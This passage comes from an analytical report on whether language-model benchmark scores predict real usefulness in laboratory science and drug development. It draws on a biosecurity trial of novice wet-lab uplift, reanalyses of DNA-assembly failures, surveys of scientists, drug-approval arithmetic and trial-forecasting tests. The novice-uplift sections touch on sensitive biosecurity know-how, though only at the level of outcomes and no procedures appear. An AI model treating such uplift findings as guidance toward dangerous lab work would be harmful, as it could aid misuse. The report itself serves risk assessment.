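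A more basic limit for judging benchmarks is that every participant with models had access to the same high-scoring ones, so the trial cannot show whether people gain more from models with higher scores. It does show that choosing models by their scores was not enough to produce a large gain for beginners. A trial that gave some people only weaker models could test this too, but each extra group would need its own participants.

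Time is a bigger obstacle to such trials than money. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that it cost $1.9 million, compared with $0.4 million to make the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million to make LAB-Bench. But the trial took four people more than a year, and developers released four leading models while it was running. The post proposes holding a trial roughly every six months to check the benchmarks that developers run on each new model. If each trial tested one generation of models, it would take four years to collect eight data points on how scores relate to uplift, and a correlation across eight models would still be very imprecise.

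### What the forecasters expected

Before anyone knew the results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median forecasts for completing all three core tasks:

| Forecasters | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) | 8% | 16% |
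| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters as a whole expected models to more than double the success rate. The virologists were furthest from the result, although their two medians imply that models would raise success by only a third, which is close to the pooled estimate. Their main error was badly overestimating how well beginners would do without a model, perhaps because people who have done a procedure for years forget how hard it was to learn. An expert who imagines a beginner using a model with a high benchmark score could make the same mistake.

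After learning the result, the forecasters expected that if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, the success rate in the group with models would be 7%, rising to 11% in 2030. They made these forecasts before a closer look at why people had failed.

### Where the beginners went wrong

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and the policy institute RAND published that closer look, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They went through the laboratory notebooks and the conversations with models, concentrating on the DNA assembly task. Before any bench work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and a suitable method for joining them. This step requires only a computer, so a language model ought to be most useful here.

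In the original analysis, 56 of the 77 people with models seemed to have got past the choice of DNA pieces, because they had requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to make the correct product, which pointed to clumsy hands as the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues counted what each person used in the last attempt. Their counts divide the 77 participants as follows:

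| Outcome of the DNA assembly task | People |
|---|---|
| Never requested any materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces or the wrong method | 31 |
| Had a workable plan but did not make the product | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 of the 56 people reached the hands-on step with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The success rate among all 56 was 21%. The hands-on work was still difficult, since 17 people failed with a workable plan, but more people (27) failed because their plan was bad.

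Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. They also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most, and handle badly written questions much better. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% in the group without models. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the people who planned well may also have been more careful at the bench, and the others would have failed there more often.

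The reanalysis cannot show that wrong advice is why models gave no advantage on this task. That explanation requires the people without models to have planned just as badly on their own. They may well have, since Hong and colleagues found that both groups requested the correct materials at similar rates, but that measure proved too generous. Some of the 31 may also have ignored good advice or left out information the model needed. The authors expect more uplift in later trials, but nobody appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models.

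### Tacit knowledge, poor questions or wrong advice

The obvious explanation for the trial's result was a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words, such as telling healthy cells from sick ones at a glance. This explanation has some support. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 17 still failed. Participants in both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video shows how to hold and move things.

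The cell-culture result fits this explanation poorly. Experts had expected that task to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the beginners managed it without a mentor or a model. It was also the task on which models seemed to help most. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people concerned with biosecurity rely too heavily on inexperience as a protection. The trial supports their argument for basic skills, but the very low success rates on the later tasks show that inexperience still limited what beginners could do.

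If tacit knowledge were the main obstacle, scores on written benchmarks could keep rising without any improvement in laboratory work. Test makers would need to include photographs or video of real work, and even then the tests would not measure the user's manual skill. AISI reports that in mid-2025 models first outperformed experts at diagnosing laboratory problems from images. But this ability helps only people who share images with the model, and 40% of the participants with models in Hong's trial never uploaded one.

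That habit is one reason to suspect that participants used the models poorly. Experts write the questions in benchmarks such as the Virology Capabilities Test in technical language and include the relevant details, while a beginner may write only that the cells look strange. Use also varied, from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) per person over the eight weeks. Participants with access to the models became less confident in them as the trial went on, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped them.

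Heavier users were not clearly more successful at cell culture. The odds ratio for heavier use was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, which is compatible with a useful benefit or none. In unpublished studies that AISI describes briefly, novices who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed at difficult laboratory tasks. Neither finding shows whether heavier use helps, because participants chose how much to use the models. Determined people may both ask more and work harder, which would make heavier use look more helpful than it is. People who are struggling may also ask more, which would make it look less helpful. A fair test would randomly assign some participants to receive much better training in asking questions, or an interface that prompts them for missing details.

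If poor questions are the problem, benchmarks should use messages from real beginners, including the vague ones. Researchers can easily put the questions recorded in the trial to new models and check whether the first reply has improved. This does not show how the beginner would have responded to the new reply, and the Oxford experiment with simulated patients is a reason not to use another model to predict that.

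Wrong advice is the best-supported explanation for beginners' failures at DNA assembly. It would also be the most encouraging explanation for benchmark designers, because it would mean that the problem was the particular tests used rather than testing in general. The models had scored well on cloning problems, but beginners using them still failed at a step that a computer can check. A more demanding test might have revealed the weakness. AISI found that models released up to October 2025 could look up the DNA sequences for a design but struggled to assemble them in the right order. The same generation of models outscored biologists with doctorates by up to 60% on open-ended questions.

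The wrong-advice explanation also makes the clearest prediction, that beginners should do noticeably better at DNA assembly with 2026 models, even with the same training and manual skill. If a lack of tacit knowledge held them back instead, more of them will start with a good plan but most will still fail. The evidence so far suggests that each explanation accounts for some of the failures, in proportions that vary by task. The reanalysis covers only one task in detail, which is not enough evidence to blame wrong advice for the low success rates on all of them.

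### People who already know something

Beginners are the natural subjects for research on misuse, but a drug company wants to know what a model does for trained staff. They can describe a problem in the right terms, notice a doubtful answer and do the bench work. On the other hand, they can already do much of what the model offers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* puts it cautiously: 

the size of the gain "may also depend on users' baseline expertise". *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also suggests that experts could use models to bridge gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring subjects.

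Medical trials give some idea of how much training matters. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a randomised trial with 68 students, half of whom could use a language model. Those with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. On one case, a rare disease of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model were right, and none of the others were. Members of the public in the Oxford trial gained nothing from their models, so the students' training may explain the difference. But the models and cases also differed, and rare diseases leave more room for help than common ones.

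People with more training do not always gain more from using a model. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which doctors with language models only slightly outperformed doctors without them on diagnosis problems. In both, the AI alone did better than the doctors using it. One reading is that people gain most when they know enough to ask a good question but can't answer it themselves. A chemist planning an unfamiliar biology experiment would fit that description better than a specialist repeating a routine one.

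Hong's trial can't test this idea because all its participants were close to beginners. Their earlier experience of biology made no clear difference to how much they gained in cell culture, but that experience varied so little that an effect would have been hard to detect.

No published randomised trial seems to have tested whether language models help trained scientists with laboratory work. According to METR, this is partly because experts are harder to recruit than students, and success is harder to define in new research than in an established procedure. Active Site says that its method could extend to people with more training, such as doctoral students. They would finish more of the tasks, so a trial of the same size would have a better chance of detecting a moderate benefit.

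## From scientists' use to outcomes in drug development

There has been no trial of how language models affect trained scientists' lab work, so the evidence has to come from surveys, usage records and experiments in other fields. It is even harder to find out whether that work leads to more medicines, because a new drug usually takes more than a decade to reach patients.

### What scientists say they gain

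Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of that time back into research. Nearly half said they used it every day. These are the scientists' own estimates, and nobody timed their work or counted their results. Several of the researchers work for Google, which sells AI models. The researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, and Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that frequent AI users may therefore be overrepresented.

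Checking the output uses up part of the time saved. Among scientists who save time, 89% spend more than a tenth of it on checking and 46% more than a quarter, or nearly two hours for someone who saves seven. The work involved depends on the field. A mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, while a biologist who gets a predicted protein function has to make the protein and test it in a living system.

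About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. The backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for 41% and shrunk for about 25%. A longer list of ideas helps a laboratory only if the new ideas are about as good as the old ones, and a count of hypotheses does not measure their quality.

The bottleneck also limits how much a model with a better benchmark score can speed up research. Suppose a project takes ten months, with six spent at the bench and four on reading, analysis and writing. A model that cuts those four months to one shortens the project to seven months. A model that did the same work instantly would shorten it to six, so further improvement could save at most one more month.

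### What scientists use models for

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) draws on about 207,000 research sessions. Scientists used Claude most on tasks that AI already does well, and less on the problems they ranked as hardest, according to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026). A Korean summary of the same research, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), reports that the fifth of tasks rated highest for AI capability got two to four times as much use, relative to the time researchers spend on each task. The lowest fifth, which includes most physical tasks, got almost none.

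Ratings of what AI can do therefore predict fairly well which tasks scientists use it for. But this comparison is between tasks, so it does not show that scientists gain more from a model with higher scores. A language model also produced the ratings, and heavy use does not prove benefit. In an accompanying survey of 528 researchers, the most important tasks were generating ideas and collecting data, and scientists used Claude relatively little for either.

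Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found a similar pattern in more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. After about a third of requests, the scientists went back to the model to clarify, check or revise its output, and they did so more often when a task needed more expertise. A benchmark of experimental design may test an important skill well but cover little of what most of these users ask for.

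### Experiments with working researchers

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a randomised trial with trained researchers, although they were social scientists. Starting in March 2026, the company recruited researchers who had not yet adopted coding agents and gave 400 of them free access to Claude Code for two months. Over six months, those 400 started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but did not submit or post more papers.

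Six months is a short time to finish a paper, so the extra projects may still lead to papers. The two groups also differed only moderately in AI use. For data analysis, 42% of those with free access used it, compared with 35% of the control group. A trial that compared regular users with people who used no AI might have found a larger effect.

The trial also shows why surveys of AI users can mislead. Researchers who had already chosen to adopt coding agents produced more research than those who had not, but assigning access at random did not raise the number of papers. People who adopt new tools early may be more productive anyway. Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, and the same doubt applies to that result.

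In 2024, Wang, Liang and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, reported in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026). They used a language model to write comments on preprints (papers posted online before formal review) and emailed the comments to the researchers behind about half of 31,020 preprints, chosen at random. Within a month, papers in that half had 12.55% more revisions than the rest. Few researchers revise a paper in any given month, so this amounts to one extra revision for every 200 papers. The other researchers received no email, so a reminder alone might have prompted some of the extra revisions, and revised papers are also not necessarily better.

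Like the novice trial, both experiments gave everyone in the treatment group the same AI tools, so neither can show whether researchers gain more from a model that scores higher.

### Three projects with laboratory results

Developers often point to projects in which a model's proposal worked in the laboratory. In one, the Virtual Lab from James Zou's group at Stanford, agents running on GPT-4o acted as a research team. They designed 92 nanobodies (small antibody-like proteins) meant to bind newer variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. In laboratory tests, two of them bound a newer variant better than the nanobodies they were based on and still bound the original virus.

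The study compared the designs with the known nanobodies that the agents had started from, so it is unclear whether human scientists would have found more or fewer with the same design software. GPT-4o's benchmark scores could hardly have predicted the result. They were far below those of today's models, and specialised programs for protein sequences and structures did much of the ranking of the designs. Zou told Hall that automation is still mainly limited to some chemistry experiments and is much harder for experiments with animals.

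In December 2025, OpenAI and the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio reported that GPT-5 had improved a standard procedure for cloning DNA. GPT-5 proposed changes, scientists carried them out, and GPT-5 used the results to propose more. The best version produced 79 times as many correct clones as the original procedure from the same amount of DNA. An experienced biologist with the same number of attempts might also have improved the procedure a lot. High scores on laboratory-protocol tests are consistent with this success, but the organisers of the novice trial also picked models based on such scores, and those models made little difference.

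FutureHouse's system Robin proposed ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. The drug helped retinal cells in a dish clear debris, but that doesn't show it would help patients see. Bisht and colleagues point out that in showcase projects like this one, people still specified the problem, provided the data and decided what would count as success. The language model's benchmark scores don't measure those human contributions.

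### Why success stories give no correlation

A collection of such projects cannot show whether scores predict usefulness, because it leaves out the failures. In a hypothetical example, laboratories run 180 projects with high-scoring models and 20 with low-scoring ones, because most laboratories buy the newest model. One project in ten succeeds in each group. If laboratories publish only their successes, readers will see 18 successes with high-scoring models and 2 with low-scoring ones. High scores will seem to predict success, even though the success rate was the same in both groups.

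Researchers who study grant funding have a similar problem. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* concludes that nobody has properly tested whether reviewers' scores predict the results of research projects. A fair test would require funding projects drawn at random from the whole range of scores and carrying them out without improvements based on the reviews. It would also need a better measure of success than citations, which are often higher for exaggerated or invalid results. A similar test of language models would require assigning projects at random to models with high, middling and low benchmark scores, and publishing every result.

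### Why drug approvals arrive too late

New medicines would be the most convincing test of a model's usefulness, but a very impractical one. Developers release new models every few months, so by the time a drug is approved, the model that helped find it will have been out of use for years. Its successors may have different strengths and weaknesses.

Approvals are also too rare to compare models by. At the FDA's success rates, a company that used one model to choose 20 drugs for trials would have a 27% chance of getting no approvals, even if the model was as good as the company's usual methods. If another model doubled the success rate, researchers would need about 330 drugs from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. IntuitionLabs cites an outside estimate of more than 173 AI-designed programmes in clinical development in early 2026, across all companies and kinds of AI,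 but warns that this count is not authoritative.

A drug can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model: the dose may be too low, the trial may enrol the wrong patients, or the company may run out of money. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, describes an AI-identified drug candidate from Verge Genomics for the nerve disease ALS, which failed to get beyond an early-stage trial. We cannot tell from a single failure whether the software was at fault, particularly in a disease where most drugs fail.

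### A better laboratory test or a faster one

If approvals come too late to judge a language model, it helps to know which earlier improvements would matter most. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) studied this with a mathematical model of drug research. They wanted to explain why the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, even though research tools improved enormously. DNA sequencing, for example, became more than a billion times faster.

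In their model, every candidate drug has two values. Y is its result in a laboratory test, such as a test on cells or mice, and R is how well it would do in people. Both follow a bell curve, and the correlation ρ between them is the test's predictive validity. A company advances the candidates whose Y is above some threshold y*, and a drug succeeds if its R is above another threshold, r*. The share of advanced candidates that succeed is then

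share of good choices = P(Y ≥ y* and R ≥ r*) / P(Y ≥ y*)

Testing more compounds lets a company be choosier. If it tests ten times as many for each one it advances, it can take the best in 10,000 where it used to take the best in 1,000. The table applies the formula to an invented case in which 1% of all candidates would succeed in people:

| Correlation between test and people | Best 1 in 1,000 | Best 1 in 10,000 |
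|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 8% | 12% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 35% |

With a poor test (a correlation of 0.2), ten times as much testing raises the share of good choices only from 5% to 6%. Improving the correlation to 0.3, without any extra testing, raises it to 8%. Starting from a correlation of 0.4, the share reaches 23% with the same improvement in correlation and 21% with ten times as much testing. Scannell and Bosley found that across much of the range they studied, raising the correlation by 0.1 helped more than increasing throughput tenfold. Throughput matters more when the test is already good and successful drugs are very rare.

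Scannell and Bosley suggest that the tests that best predict human response fall out of use. These tests soon lead to good treatments, so companies move on to other diseases, where the tests are worse. This is a hypothesis that their model does not prove. Their finding that predictive validity matters is better supported, since they got similar results when they replaced the bell curve with several other distributions.

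A language model could improve either throughput or the correlation in this calculation. Designing molecules ten times as fast for the same misleading mouse test would mainly add throughput. The correlation improves if the model helps scientists notice that the mice lack the relevant human biology. LifeSciBench's task on the Alzheimer's antibody tests something close to this skill, but most chemistry benchmarks reward finding or describing molecules.

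In the model, adding a second laboratory test can make choices worse if it agrees closely with the first but has little connection to results in people. Similarly, two benchmarks can rank language models identically even if neither ranking predicts well which model helps find better drugs.

### Faster candidates compared with better targets

An example using the FDA's stage success rates shows how speed differs from better choices. Suppose 100 drugs enter phase 1 each year, 70% of them pass, 33% of those pass phase 2, and 27.5% of those (the middle of the FDA's range) pass phase 3. For simplicity, suppose also that the regulator approves every drug that passes phase 3 and that preclinical work takes four years.

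| Scenario | Enter phase 1 | Pass phase 1 | Pass phase 2 | Approvals per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 70 | 23 | 6.4 |
| Preclinical time halves, same trial budget | 100 | 70 | 23 | 6.4 |
| Preclinical time halves, trial budget doubles | 200 | 140 | 46 | 12.7 |
| Better targets, so 50% pass phase 2 | 100 | 70 | 35 | 9.6 |

If a language model halves preclinical time and the budget for trials stays the same, each drug reaches patients two years sooner, which patients and companies would value, but the number of approvals per year does not change. To double approvals, companies would also have to run twice as many trials. The cost of trials per approved drug would not fall, because each approval would still require about 16 drugs to enter phase 1.

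Better targets raise approvals by half without more drugs entering trials, although more of those drugs go on to phase 3, which is expensive. Each approval then requires only about 10 drugs to enter phase 1. A gain of this size seems possible because drug programmes with genetic evidence for their target were 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without. But no benchmark comes with evidence that language models scoring higher on it pick such targets more often.

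A more detailed analysis, *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026) by Andreas Bender, Scannell and others, reached a similar conclusion. It compared equal improvements in speed, cost and success rates. According to a co-author's account, Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026), better clinical success had the largest effect, especially around phase 2. Yet much of the work on AI concerns the search for molecules that bind to a target, because researchers have plenty of labelled data and quick feedback there. Those conditions also make it easy to write benchmarks for that search, which is probably why the benchmarks cluster there too.

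### The clinical record of AI-discovered drugs

No AI-discovered drug has yet completed clinical trials and reached patients, according to Scientific Computing World. Bilodeau reports that the few that have entered trials tend to do better in phase 1 than other drugs, but that the advantage may not last. In the arithmetic above, if phase 1 success rose from 70% to 85% and the later rates stayed the same, approvals would rise from 6.4 to 7.7 a year. If the extra drugs that passed phase 1 all failed in phase 2, approvals would stay at 6.4 a year and companies would pay for more failed trials.

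One of the most advanced candidates is Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, for a disease that scars the lungs. IntuitionLabs reports that over 12 weeks in a phase 2a trial, the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the group on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 ml in the placebo group. This is promising for a disease in which lung function normally declines, but each group had fewer than 20 patients, so a larger trial could find a much smaller effect.

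Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib is closer to the market. Gardner (2026), in *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*, reported in June that the drug had beaten an approved pill with the same target. The FDA should decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Some people count zasocitinib as an AI drug because its discoverers used software from the company Schrödinger, but that software relies largely on physics simulations of how molecules bind. Whether its approval would be the first for an AI-discovered drug therefore depends on how people define AI.

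Santoro (2026) describes 2026 as the first year in which a meaningful group of AI-designed drugs reaches phase 3. The results will provide a lot of evidence about the AI methods of several years ago but almost none about language-model benchmarks. Rentosertib came from programs built to find targets and generate molecules, and it was in human trials before ChatGPT existed. CAMPER, also a specialised design platform, produced the antimicrobial peptide that Drug Target Review (2026) presents as a striking preclinical success.

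Even the outcomes of future drugs may not clearly show how useful language models are. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists use language models mainly for general analysis, coding and writing, and use specialised models for predictions in their own field. If a drug succeeds after a chemist has used both, nobody will be able to tell how much the language model contributed.

### Forecasting trials that have just ended

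Researchers can test a model before its own drugs reach patients by having it forecast how other companies' trials will end and comparing the forecasts with what happens. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, tested four language models this way, using the entries for 675 phase 3 cancer trials in the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov. The models predicted which trials would run to completion.

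Fezzi found two ways a model could get a high score without judging the trial's design. Some models had memorized how older trials ended. The registry entries also revealed outcomes, because for a stopped trial they show how many patients had joined before it stopped. If a trial of this kind would normally need 600 patients and the entry shows 43, a model can predict that the trial stopped early without any knowledge of cancer.

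A fairer test used 136 trials whose status became final after GPT-5.5's training data ended in December 2025. In 72% of pairs of one completed and one stopped trial, Claude Opus 5.5 rated the completed trial as more likely to finish (95% interval 64% to 80%). The figure was 65% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for the weakest of the four models, and guessing would give 50%. Claude's lead over GPT-5.5 does not seem to come from memorized outcomes. The lead was largest on trials that ended too recently for their outcomes to be in either model's training data, and it almost disappeared on trials whose outcomes only Claude's training data could have included.

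Trial completion is still a poor stand-in for success. A completed trial may show that the drug is useless, and a company may stop a trial of a good drug because it cannot find enough patients. Forecasts of whether phase 2 trials will show a benefit would be closer to the decisions that matter. Researchers could ask 30 models for the same forecasts before the results come out, at little cost, and that would be enough models to estimate a correlation with benchmark scores.

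### Testing models on new discoveries

Forecasting does not test a model's ability to find something new. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, tried to measure that ability at ARIA, a British research funding agency. They built five virtual worlds, each with about five hidden laws that differ from those on Earth, and gave an agent instruments for running experiments. A model cannot have read about these laws, and ordinary scientific knowledge may mislead it.

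GPT-5.5 discovered all five laws of the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash discovered two. In a world about cause and effect, Gemini discovered every law and GPT-5.5 missed one. In the worlds modelled on ecology, physics and genetics, neither found more than three of the five. These figures probably overstate both models' abilities, because they come from the best of three runs and the scoring did not penalize false laws. The experiment is also still a benchmark, so researchers would have to show that models that do well in invented worlds also do well in a laboratory.

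The basic study described earlier, in which technicians test the compounds that each model picks, would be more convincing. Old data cannot replace these tests, because a program can learn a shortcut that works only in the old data. The supplement to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* describes an analysis of bitter compounds that picked out parts of sugar rings as a sign of bitterness. Many natural products are bitter and many contain sugars, so the two often occur together. A program that relied on this sign might do well on other compounds from the same collection but fail on newly made ones.

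To tell a model with a 3% hit rate from one with a 5% hit rate, such a test would need about 1,500 compounds from each. This is feasible for automated screening of compounds that a company already owns, but expensive if chemists have to make each one. No published study seems to have tested enough language models this way to compare the results with the models' benchmark scores.

A drug company could also compare a model with its own chemists on current projects. At each decision, the model and the chemists would separately choose the next compounds. The company would make both sets, and the people measuring them would not know who chose each compound. This would avoid a weakness of tests such as Gamow LabBench, in which the laboratory's past choice counts as correct even though nobody ran the alternative.

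Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 chemistry study in which a machine-learning program, trained partly on unpublished failed experiments, was better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new vanadium compounds. The program was not a language model, but the study tested it against the chemists in new experiments.

Such a comparison would take a company a long time because it requires many decisions. If the model's choices turned out better in 30 of 50 decisions, the 95% interval for its true success rate would run from about 46% to 74%, so the chemists could still be as good or slightly better. With 120 wins in 200 decisions, the interval would narrow to between 53% and 67%. Comparing several models would take longer, because they often suggest the same things, and the company can't learn which of two models is better from a decision on which they agree. Bisht and colleagues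 found that 12 leading models from four developers gave similar answers when asked for scientific hypotheses.
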